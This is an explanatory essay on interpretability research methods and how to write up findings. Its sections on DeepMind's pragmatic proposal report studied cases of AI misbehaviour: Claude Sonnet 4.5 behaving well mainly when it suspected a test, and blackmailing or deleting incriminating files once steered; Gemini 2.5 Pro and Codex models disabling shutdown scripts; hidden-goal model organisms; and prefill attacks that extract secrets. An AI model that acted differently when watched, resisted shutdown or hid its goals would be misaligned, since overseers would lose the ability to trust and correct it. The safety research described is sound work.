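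Reliability may matter more for discovery than a small gain in probing performance. Barez and colleagues list instability as a known fault of SAEs, since retraining from a different random start can produce different features. The main improvement in *Beyond SAEs* is more consistent results across training runs. A researcher who finds an unexpected feature could then check whether it reappears in a second dictionary before studying it further.

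## Judging research by tasks outside interpretability

An SAE can score well for reconstruction and still be little help in detecting harmful requests. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind drew a general rule from this and similar experiences. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as it could. It now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and checks its progress on tasks whose results would interest someone outside interpretability.

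The advice depends only partly on AGI arriving soon. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. But it also thinks research with frequent feedback makes faster progress over any period, so it would recommend something similar to people with other long-term goals.

### From a distant goal to a task on today's models

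A focused project starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could lead to the outcome the researcher wants. The researcher picks a problem that this account depends on and makes it the North Star. The North Star usually concerns future models and can't be tested directly, so the researcher also needs a proxy task on a model that exists now. Google DeepMind suggests checking a proxy task by imagining that you have succeeded at it and asking whether you would then believe you had made progress toward the North Star.

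The proposal includes these cases:

| Project | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Stop models from behaving differently when they think someone is testing them | Suppress this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Shutdown resistance | Tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned has a harmless explanation | Find a small change to the prompt that stops Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting |
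| Concept ablation | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from its training data | Keep a model from learning a cue that is present in every training example, without changing the data |
| Hidden-goal game | Identify hidden goals in future systems | Discover a goal that other researchers have trained into a model |

In an exploratory project, the researcher starts in a robustly useful setting, follows their curiosity for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then looks for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found. The team advises anyone who can't find one to move on, or to extend the period once at most, and to discuss this decision with someone outside the project. For less experienced researchers it often recommends a mixture, in which they set a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days and then decide whether to change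 it.

The final test of a finding shouldn't rely only on interpretability concepts. Suppose a researcher thinks a direction represents "this is a test". They could report that an SAE element has a causal effect and that its top examples mention tests. Google DeepMind would be more convinced if steering with a vector made from prompts about testing changed how often the model resorts to blackmail, because that result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the examples.

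A proxy task can be a test of a simple prediction. For example, if a single direction produces a model's refusals, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests. Such a test is enough for a project meant to explain a behaviour that already matters for safety. If the project proposes a new method, researchers also have to compare it with existing ones.

Objective tests help researchers find out what is true, but Nanda points out in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a true finding may still be useless. He therefore wants tests that also bear on an important goal. He distinguishes this pragmatic approach, which uses a task only as evidence about something else, from applied interpretability, which aims to solve practical problems of today.

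### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model did nothing misaligned in any of them, but remarked more than 80 per cent of the time that the situation looked like a test. The perfect score could therefore mean that the model behaves well in general, or only when it suspects a test.

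To separate these explanations, the researchers tried to make the model treat the scenarios as real. They collected 14 vectors that might represent the idea of a test or a fiction. Ten were SAE elements, including some that had become more active on such scenarios during training. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted the activations at the end of each pair and steered the model in the opposite direction at every token:

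$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. The results depended on the vector and on the test:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
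| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The team also steered with ten random SAE elements at the same strength as the chosen ones. None of these produced a misaligned action, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction wasn't enough to cause the effect. A less interesting explanation is that the vectors also contained something about bad behaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual.

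Google DeepMind summarises the result as a rise from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. The 8 per cent is the highest figure from 14 vectors on one test, where most of the vectors produced between 0 and 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of these scenarios and in more than 40 per cent of those about research sabotage, so the new model seems to have improved, though by less than its perfect scores suggested.

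The two accounts also disagree about why the model behaved well. Google DeepMind writes that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool anyone, and suspects that recognising a test may remind it of its principles. When steered, the model mostly followed harmful instructions and rarely pursued bad aims of its own.

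The case is also weaker evidence against SAEs than the pragmatic proposal suggests. Google DeepMind says the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts. Anthropic doesn't rank prompt-pair vectors against SAE vectors in its discussion, and in a separate set of automated audits, it singles out one of each for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour.

Still, the experiment gave the company information that it couldn't get from the test scores alone, and it didn't require a full explanation of the model. It was more useful for measuring the problem than for solving it, and steering had not made a similar set of tests trustworthy for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic withheld the full results of those tests because the model so often said it was being tested, according to a passage from its system card quoted by Willison.

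### Trying the simplest methods first

Google DeepMind thinks interpretability researchers, including its own team, are too fond of elaborate techniques. It recommends choosing a problem where looking inside the model seems likely to help, then trying whatever takes the least effort, even if that doesn't involve looking inside. The usual methods are prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering, probing and prefill attacks (writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is"). The team was surprised to find that prefill attacks were the best available way to extract secret knowledge from some models.

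The shutdown study investigated whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was protecting itself when it disabled a shutdown script, which it sometimes did even after being told to let people shut it down. Analysing the activations of such a large model would have taken substantial resources, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, which suggested that its instructions conflicted. When they edited the prompt to remove the conflict, the model stopped resisting shutdown, and they ended their investigation.

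Stopping there was sensible for that model, since the edited prompt tested a prediction, which held. The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team speculates that models trained heavily on programming may treat the script as a coding puzzle.

The team no longer thinks that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous. Reading activations and reading text can both mislead, so the team tries to refute its hypotheses and gathers evidence from several methods. Complicated methods also add settings to tune and places for bugs, and these problems are worst on large models, where each experiment is slow.

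However, what counts as simple depends on the tools a researcher already has. A group that can easily produce a map of a model's internal steps should treat that as a standard technique. The team still wants new methods. When the standard methods fail on a well-chosen task, it advises investigating why, using the findings to develop a new method, and then comparing that method with the standard ones.

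### Tasks that researchers build themselves

Sometimes no existing model shows the problem in a convenient form. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns from flawed data. For example, a capable model might notice throughout training that it is in a training environment, and learn to behave well only there. They built an extreme version of the problem, in which every training example contained the misleading cue.

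This makes the task hard for a clear reason. If the cue is present in only 90 per cent of the examples, the remaining 10 per cent show the model that the cue isn't what matters. If it is always present, the data fit the intended rule and the shortcut equally well, so a method has to use information from somewhere else. The researchers first tried removing the unwanted directions from the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, but this didn't work. They succeeded by removing those directions from the activations during fine-tuning:

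$$h' = h - U U^{\top} h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the unwanted concepts. If there is only one such direction, (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along that direction. The model can no longer reduce its errors by using the direction, so training favors solutions that don't rely on it.

Google DeepMind reports that this helped prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers changed both the method and the datasets during the project but kept the same aim. The method requires someone to identify the unwanted concept, and a model might still learn the cue through directions that the researchers missed.

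Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic devised the hidden-goal game as a test of understanding. One group trained a model to have a secret goal, and other researchers tried to find out what it was. The investigators also received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious texts from the model's training. Google DeepMind points out that some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, and that it is unclear whether they would work on a real model with a hidden goal.

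### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

The weakness of the hidden-goal game is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it their target. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

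Even honest researchers run into this when they choose the best of many methods. Suppose that a method's score on the proxy task is

$$P = T + Q$$

where $T$ is how much the method would help with the North Star and $Q$ is how well it happens to suit the quirks of the task. Measure all three relative to the average method. If $T$ and $Q$ are independent and follow bell curves, the expected real benefit of a method with score $P$ is

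$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_Q^2}\,P$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ are the variances of $T$ and $Q$. If the two vary equally, a method that beats the average by 4 points on the task probably has a real advantage of only 2. Repeating the same task won't reveal this, because the method will suit its quirks again. A second task with different quirks and the same North Star would be more informative.

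The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies by asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal, what it leaves out, and what happens on different data. When the proxy no longer measures progress toward the North Star, the researcher should adjust or replace it. This is good advice, but it doesn't include a way to notice when that has happened, which is difficult when the North Star concerns models that don't exist yet.

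Research on evaluation awareness shows how easily someone could optimise the wrong thing. Searching for the steering vector that produced the most misbehaviour might have found one that simply pushed the model to misbehave. Lindsey therefore thinks researchers should optimise how well steering suppresses the model's awareness of the test, and measure misbehaviour without optimising for it. Suppressing awareness isn't enough by itself, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning a test without making it any more likely to blackmail someone.

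Today's models can also be poor substitutes for future ones. In the comments on Google DeepMind's proposal, one person argued that prefill attacks may work only because current models don't expect them, and suggested teaching a model organism about such attacks to see whether they still work. Someone replied that model organisms do suit narrow questions like this, but that real models are preferable when they already show the problem. A researcher could do both, using the real model to find out whether a method works now and the model organism to test a specific way it might fail later.

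### Whether tasks get in the way of discovery

Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them too much during the research. The work on evaluation awareness began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward treating its situation as real use. In another project, led by Christina Lu, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction that seemed to represent the character, and only then applied it to tasks, such as making a model harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities.

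Google DeepMind accepts that the second project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with a proxy task, but replies that Lindsey's team of five is unusual. The team is among the first to examine new frontier models, can read private training data, and has very good research taste, so it is likely to find something important wherever it looks. This is a plausible reason for giving most people stricter advice. It also means the time limit is partly a substitute for access and experience, so a researcher with a rich, unexplored setting could reasonably relax it.

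Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in the same online discussion. He thinks that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could hardly have predicted how mechanics or the theory of evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He also worried about pragmatic projects such as making models act the same when tested as they do otherwise. This work could help to fix models, but it could turn into a way of producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He still considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety work.

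Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the same company as Nanda, answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that many people think incremental methods can substantially reduce the risks of AI. He gave monitoring chains of thought and interpreting reasoning models as examples of work that could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this in advance. Ngo replied that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought a contribution has to aim at something principled to be reliably good, and he was unsure whether much other safety work helps, does harm or makes no difference. Their main disagreement is about whether practical safety engineering helps on average, and examples from the history of physics or biology can't settle that. These examples are also selected for success, since Newton and Darwin are famous because their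 open-ended work succeeded.

Google DeepMind concedes that Ngo's side may be right on the narrower question of breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much undirected science the field needs, and they want some researchers to continue it. They defend their advice as a correction because they think many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work and stay with unproductive ideas for too long. But they give no figures for how many researchers do each kind of work, and they say it is hard to tell whether too many are pursuing full reverse engineering.

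David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defended basic science at a workshop that month. Bau (2025), *In Defense of Curiosity*, recounts how glassmakers in Venice around 1600 had made their decorative art practical by producing spectacles. Galileo used their glass to build a better telescope, and the Venetian senators raised his salary because it could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking and belief are, because researchers can take a second kind of intelligence apart.

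One reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been concerned with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed, added some of this background to the essay, and said that some questions matter more than others. This brings him closer to the DeepMind team, which also wants curiosity with a purpose. They still differ about what the purpose can be, since there is no two-week test for questions about the nature of thought.

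Bau gives priority to helping people understand more in a world full of capable AI, rather than to catching deceptive models. His example is a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. That project would pass a demanding practical test, since researchers can check whether the players learned something, but the test has little to do with AGI safety.

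### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which may leave the programmer with a misleading picture. A proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

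Second, Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants methods that researchers understand well enough to tell whether they will still work. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works, for example, doesn't know when the fix will fail. The DeepMind team agrees that such understanding would be valuable but thinks complete reverse engineering remains far out of reach. Its reasons include self-repair, the persistent errors of SAEs, and long tasks in which a model samples many tokens and uses outside tools.

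Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. He proposes two kinds of measurement:

- **Feature quality:** write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation alone to predict its activations, put the predictions into the model, and see how much worse the model becomes.
- **Circuit faithfulness:** apply causal scrubbing, or a stricter successor, and see how much of the model's performance survives.

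If "mentions basketball" fully explained a feature, replacing the feature's real values with values predicted from that label would not harm the model's performance. Gao says every existing method currently scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones and raise the standard gradually. Researchers have less incentive to meet a stricter standard because their results may look less impressive, and he wants the field to reward rigour more.

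These measures can show whether an explanation is becoming more accurate, which reconstruction error alone can't, but they don't show whether the accuracy is useful. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by the same practical results as other research, while Gao is willing to wait for those results. He grants that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

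One commenter on his essay asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about a model, no one could hold that much detail in mind. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't help, because a reliable answer would still require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. A weaker aim would be answers that are usually right and better supported than those from simple methods, but the commenter found it hard to see why work with that aim should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic. The sceptical views Potts answers include a general version of this objection, that faithful explanations of a complex system must become too complex to use.

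Another commenter gave a better reason to keep ambitious research going. If developers use a probe to find bad behaviour and then train the model until the probe no longer detects any, the model may only learn to behave badly in ways the probe misses. This is another case of Goodhart's law, because the training optimises against the probe. A deeper explanation could help developers find and correct the cause of the behaviour. This argument supports using interpretability to diagnose problems, but it doesn't show that the explanation has to be complete.

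Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), criticizes the pragmatic approach for a different reason. He argues that it judges work by two standards, whether it improves understanding and whether it improves a safety metric, and that the second comes to override the first. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort but have to compete with simple methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever beat those baselines, whether or not it improved understanding. He wants researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

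The danger is real for anyone whose funding or publications depend on winning such comparisons. But Google DeepMind already applies different standards to different projects. A project that proposes a method should beat the baselines, while one that explains a phenomenon has to make a surprising prediction that turns out to be right. Under the second standard, a finding such as Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" representation can count as a success without improving any product. Yogesh's criticism is strongest where researchers present a useful tool as an explanation. He is especially critical of methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words, because the description may include thoughts that the activations don't contain.

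*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a third course that relies on methods of this kind. It suggests training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting what the model will do from its activations, and making what the assistant learns readable by people. In a system called Predictive Concept Decoders, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model from that list alone. Developers train the pair on large amounts of web text and then on questions from users.

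According to the proposal, ambitious researchers are right that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and pragmatic researchers are right to test their ideas on real behaviour. The proposed method would improve with more data and computing power, unlike a method that needs a person to examine every circuit. However, any complete understanding would belong to the assistant. People could inspect the list of concepts, but the decoder could still guess at an answer that the list doesn't support. Questions with checkable answers, such as what happens when someone removes a particular neuron, would expose some of these guesses.

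### Earlier calls for usefulness and the 2026 guide

Other people had been asking for practical results for years. Orgad and colleagues describe part of this history. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim warned that without clear criteria, researchers might prefer intuitively appealing methods to useful ones. Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. A 2024 study by Marius Mosbach and colleagues found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for ideas, and seldom because the papers changed how they train or evaluate models. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, one of many works that justify the field by its value for AI safety. One commenter on the DeepMind proposal had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and thought the field's disappointing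 results were entirely foreseeable.

Orgad and colleagues (2026) call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. The actions should be ones that people wouldn't otherwise have taken. Their guide draws partly on discussions at a 2025 workshop on "actionable interpretability", held at a major machine learning conference. Even there, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

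They rate research on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action helps. They rate the study of Mary and John low on both, though they consider such exploratory work essential. They rate the safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 high on both. The high rating seems fair if the action was to reconsider how far to trust the tests, but less so if it was to repair them.

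The criteria for success depend on what the research is supposed to change:

| Intended effect | What researchers should measure |
|---|---|
| Change a model's output | Whether the method beats prompting or fine-tuning, whether the explanation identifies the real cause, whether the result carries over to other models and data, and whether unrelated abilities survive |
| Help people use a model | Whether they make better or faster decisions, whether they understand the explanation, and whether it stays the same under small changes |
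| Shape policy or future models | Whether regulators and safety teams can do something that was not feasible before, or do it at a lower cost |

A method can do well in one row and badly in another. An explanation of a medical model's diagnosis might correctly identify the cause and still be useless to a doctor who can't follow it. Measuring that usefulness requires experiments with people, which interpretability researchers seldom run.

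The guide ends with a checklist. Researchers should

- define a specific problem,
- identify who could act on the findings,
- propose concrete actions,
- carry out the action themselves where possible,
- test it on large models and realistic data, and
- use the measures in the table.

Much of this agrees with Google DeepMind's advice, but Orgad and colleagues also count better performance and better human decisions as successes. Some safety researchers consider improving performance risky because it could speed up the development of dangerous systems. The guide by Orgad and colleagues also names an audience, while the DeepMind team mostly writes for researchers who already share its goal. Orgad and colleagues don't want to require immediate usefulness, and they accept Bau's point that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They still think researchers should keep track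 of usefulness.

### What researchers did with the proposal in 2026

Companies continued to examine their models' internals before release. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists this among Anthropic's alignment tests. The DeepMind team had recommended this kind of use, although Anthropic was doing it before the team's proposal appeared.

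Others continued ambitious research. One 2026 post that links to Gao's essay presents uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. Another reports on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability, and a third discusses activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A June post that links to *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* is about building better activation oracles. A February post that also links to it is about testing auditing methods against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Such tests would address part of the problem with proxies.

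None of this compares the two approaches. Google DeepMind describes several of its cases as stylised histories, and it chose them after they had succeeded. To find out whether its process works better, someone would also have to count the projects its researchers dropped after two weeks and see what became of similar ideas in groups that kept working on them.

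## Writing up and presenting findings

Other people can build on a result only if they can tell what the researchers found and check the evidence. Nanda gives most of his advice on writing up results in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025), which expands on the distillation stage of his research process. Most of his experience is with interpretability papers, and he expects many researchers to disagree with him on important points.

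### Reducing a project to a few claims

Nanda thinks readers rarely remember more than a few sentences of a paper, so the researcher has to choose those sentences. He recommends one to three specific claims that fit a common theme, each with one to three key experiments. To find these claims, the researcher can list what they have learned, show the list to someone else and see which results that person asks about. Explaining the project aloud or planning a talk also helps.

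He uses the paper on addition modulo 113 as an example. The team claimed to have reverse-engineered the network, and supported this with interventions and an analysis of the network's weights and activations. They also claimed that the circuit forms gradually, and supported this with measurements taken throughout training.

For each claim, researchers should ask whether it could be false even if the evidence is true. This happened to Nanda in another project on toy networks. Before the team had its key evidence, he predicted from mathematical theory which algorithm a network would use, and felt very confident. Follow-up work found that the correct explanation was a different one involving the same branch of mathematics. He therefore values several kinds of evidence. A second experiment adds little if you can guess its result from the first. He also advises checking at least three-quarters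 of the experiments worth mentioning before starting to write.

Researchers also have to say which part of their work is new. The study of refusals, for example, was new in finding a direction that represents refusal in a model and using it to disable refusals cheaply. Researchers already knew that a model can represent a concept as a direction and that people can remove a model's safety training.

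### Writing in stages

Nanda suggests expanding these claims into a paper step by step:

1. Write the claims, the reasons they matter and the main evidence as bullet points.
2. Draft the abstract.
3. Outline the introduction and then the whole paper, still in bullet points.
4. Write the introduction.
5. Make rough versions of the main figures and check whether they support the claims.
6. Write the full draft, then edit it repeatedly.

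He recommends getting feedback after each step, since a mentor can comment on an outline much faster than on eight pages of dense prose. The abstract should start with an uncontroversial sentence that introduces the topic, then give the problem, the main result, the evidence (with a concrete number if possible), and the reason the result matters.

Nanda says, only half joking, that researchers should spend about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because each gets about the same total attention from readers. For example, if 1,000 people spend one minute on the abstract, 100 spend ten minutes on the introduction, and 20 spend 50 minutes on the rest, each part gets 1,000 minutes of reading.

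He usually tells people to start writing a month before a conference deadline. Writing often exposes missing experiments, because the researcher has to put each claim next to its evidence. After months of work on a model, a researcher may be convinced that a certain head copies names, partly because of dozens of small results they never recorded. When they write the claim down, they may find that their only presentable evidence is one ablation, with no comparison to other heads. They can run that comparison if they have a month left, but with two days left they can only weaken the claim or submit it without enough evidence. A month may be too short for projects with slow experiments, such as those that involve training models.

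### Writing for acceptance

Researchers can start writing before they think about acceptance. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda warns that those who think about acceptance from the start may choose evidence that reviewers will like over evidence that settles the question. This also affects which questions they ask. For example, carefully repeating an important but shaky published result could change many people's minds, but reviewers may consider the work unoriginal, so an ambitious new claim with weaker evidence looks like a better use of time. Nanda would count the replication as novel, because his test is whether a result changes the probabilities he assigns to things he cares about.

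He advises the people he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project and to package it for a conference only near the end. If the packaging made the paper worse, they can undo those changes in the public version.

*Paper Writing Best Practices*, from the major machine-learning conference ICML, describes reviewers more favourably, saying their job is to model the typical reader. If they do that well, writing clearly for reviewers is the same as writing clearly for readers. Nanda's warning is therefore more convincing about choosing questions than about presentation. Orgad and colleagues also criticise the incentives, but for a different reason. They say a new method can get into a conference with no demonstrated use, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

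### How strongly to word a claim

Researchers can overstate a component's relationship to a behaviour, or how widely the finding applies. The verb they choose mainly determines which relationship they claim. The table's example is the activation at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The sport is decodable from the activation | A probe identifies the sports of athletes it wasn't trained on, and does better than on suitable control labels |
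| The activation affects the answer | Changing the activation changes the answer, and random changes of the same size don't have the same effect |
| The activation is necessary for the answer | Removing the information about the sport makes the model fail, under a stated kind of ablation |
| These components implement a lookup from athlete to sport | Changes to each intermediate step have the effects that the lookup predicts, on new athletes too, and rival algorithms predict the results less well |

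An activation can affect the model's answer without being necessary for it, for example if another component carries the same information. Common verbs such as "encodes" and "represents" could mean either that a probe can find the information or that the model uses it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* examined 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing what each experiment could establish with what the wording suggested. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The paper attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The result depends on how the paper interpreted the verbs, since some researchers probably write "encodes" out of habit without meaning anything causal. But readers can't tell whether a causal meaning is intended, so a plainer verb is safer.

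Lin and Liu (2026), in a *Position* paper on causal claims, think that better wording isn't enough. They want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment singles out the claimed cause. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and researchers often cited a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what would make the score count as support. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. Two people then coded 30 papers and found the same general pattern, though exact counts depended on the coding rules.

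One proposal is that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For example, someone who removes an attention head, sees little effect and calls the head unimportant is assuming that other components don't compensate for the loss (self-repair). They could test this by measuring the head's direct effect.

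In Nanda's writing guide, the evidence a claim needs depends on how widely it applies. "We found a case where this happens" needs one trustworthy example, "this generally happens" needs evidence from many contexts, and "this is the best method for these two situations" needs strong alternatives tested in both. He also includes guarantees that something is always true as a type of claim, but says he has never seen a convincing one for neural networks.

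Suppose a paper on the Mary and John sentences contained this claim:

> GPT-2 Small uses a circuit of 26 attention heads to identify indirect objects.

"Uses" suggests that this is the whole normal mechanism, and "indirect objects" suggests that it works for any sentence. The published evidence supports something narrower:

> We tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When we kept 26 attention heads and the MLP layers, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model retained 87 per cent of its average preference for the right name. The circuit is incomplete, and we have not explained what the MLP layers contribute.

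This is too long for most abstracts, but a shorter version can still be accurate: "26 attention heads account for most of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name in one kind of sentence."

### Figures and captions

*Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, a list of general advice for machine-learning papers, recommends giving each figure a single message and considering how readers could misinterpret it. Interpretability figures are especially easy to misread because they show quantities that most readers have no intuition for.

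| Figure | Likely misreading | What the caption should include |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | A strong weight means that the head moved important information | Layer and head, which axis shows the position receiving information, and whether the figure shows one prompt or an average |
| Patching results | A dark square marks where the model stores the answer | Metric, normalisation, kind of patch, replacement values and number of prompts |
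| Feature dashboard, which collects texts that activate a feature | The top examples show everything the feature responds to | Source of the texts, how the researchers chose them, and how strongly each activates the feature |

Attention weights are never negative, so a colour scale from white at zero to dark works well. Patching effects can be negative, so Nanda recommends white for zero with a different colour on each side. Otherwise, a head that pushes toward the wrong answer may look like one that does nothing. He also advises against relying on red and green, since about 4 per cent of people can't easily tell them apart.

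Captions have to include the normalisation because the same result can look very different without it. In the earlier patching example, where the logit difference was −2 in the corrupted run, 1 after the patch and 4 in the clean run, the researcher could report an increase of 3, or half of the gap between the two runs. If there are only two possible answers, they could also report a rise in probability from 12 to 73 per cent. All three are correct. A useful caption might read:

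> This is the normalised logit difference (Mary minus John) after restoring each head's clean output in the corrupted run, averaged over 500 sentence pairs. A value of 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. The corrupted sentences replace the second "John" with "Mary".

The caption should also state the strength of an intervention. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) show how suppressing one group of features changes the others, giving each group's activation as a fraction of its original value. They set the suppressed features to the negative of their original values, which is a larger change than setting them to zero, and choose the range of layers where the suppression has the largest effect on the output. They state both choices, which readers need to judge the size of the effects.

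For each feature, the team shows texts at several levels of activation, from the strongest down toward zero, and includes 50 randomly chosen features from each model. For arithmetic, the set of inputs is small enough that the team can plot a feature's activation on every two-digit addition problem instead of choosing examples. Diagonal stripes in these plots mean that the feature responds to certain sums.

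### Interactive articles

Some researchers publish interactive figures. Distill, an online journal that Olah co-founded, made this style popular in machine learning. It published the early circuits essays before it stopped taking new work in 2021. Anthropic now publishes similar figures in its Transformer Circuits Thread.

Its most elaborate example is the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. To make one, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive. They then replace the MLP layers with these features, keep the model's original attention patterns, and add error nodes to make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

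$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. If a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a basketball feature, it contributes 2.

In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from the name to basketball features and then to the answer. Another leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of sports in general. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Michael Jordan" features and the "sport" features separately. Each time, the answer changed a lot but the features on the other path changed much less, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

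Readers of the article see a heavily simplified version of the full graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The software first removes connections with little influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes a graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and the default version, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. Readers can open the interactive graph behind the diagram to check a box's label or follow a path the diagram leaves out.

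Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They consider the interface one of their main contributions, because the raw graphs were not very useful without it. But the interface takes time to learn, and exploring a finished graph isn't the same as running a new experiment.

### How Anthropic reported the limits

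Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as success cases from a biased sample, and say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They offer the examples as existence proofs. For instance, they found the model sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, but found features for the planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

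They also treat each graph as a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model rather than the original. They fixed the features' labels and groups first, so that the results couldn't influence them, and then tested the hypothesis by changing features in the original model. The companion paper gives examples where the method fails. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction of "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, because the method doesn't explain attention patterns. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

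The researchers were also open about results that only partly fitted their explanation. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given a last digit of 2, but the model answered 91.

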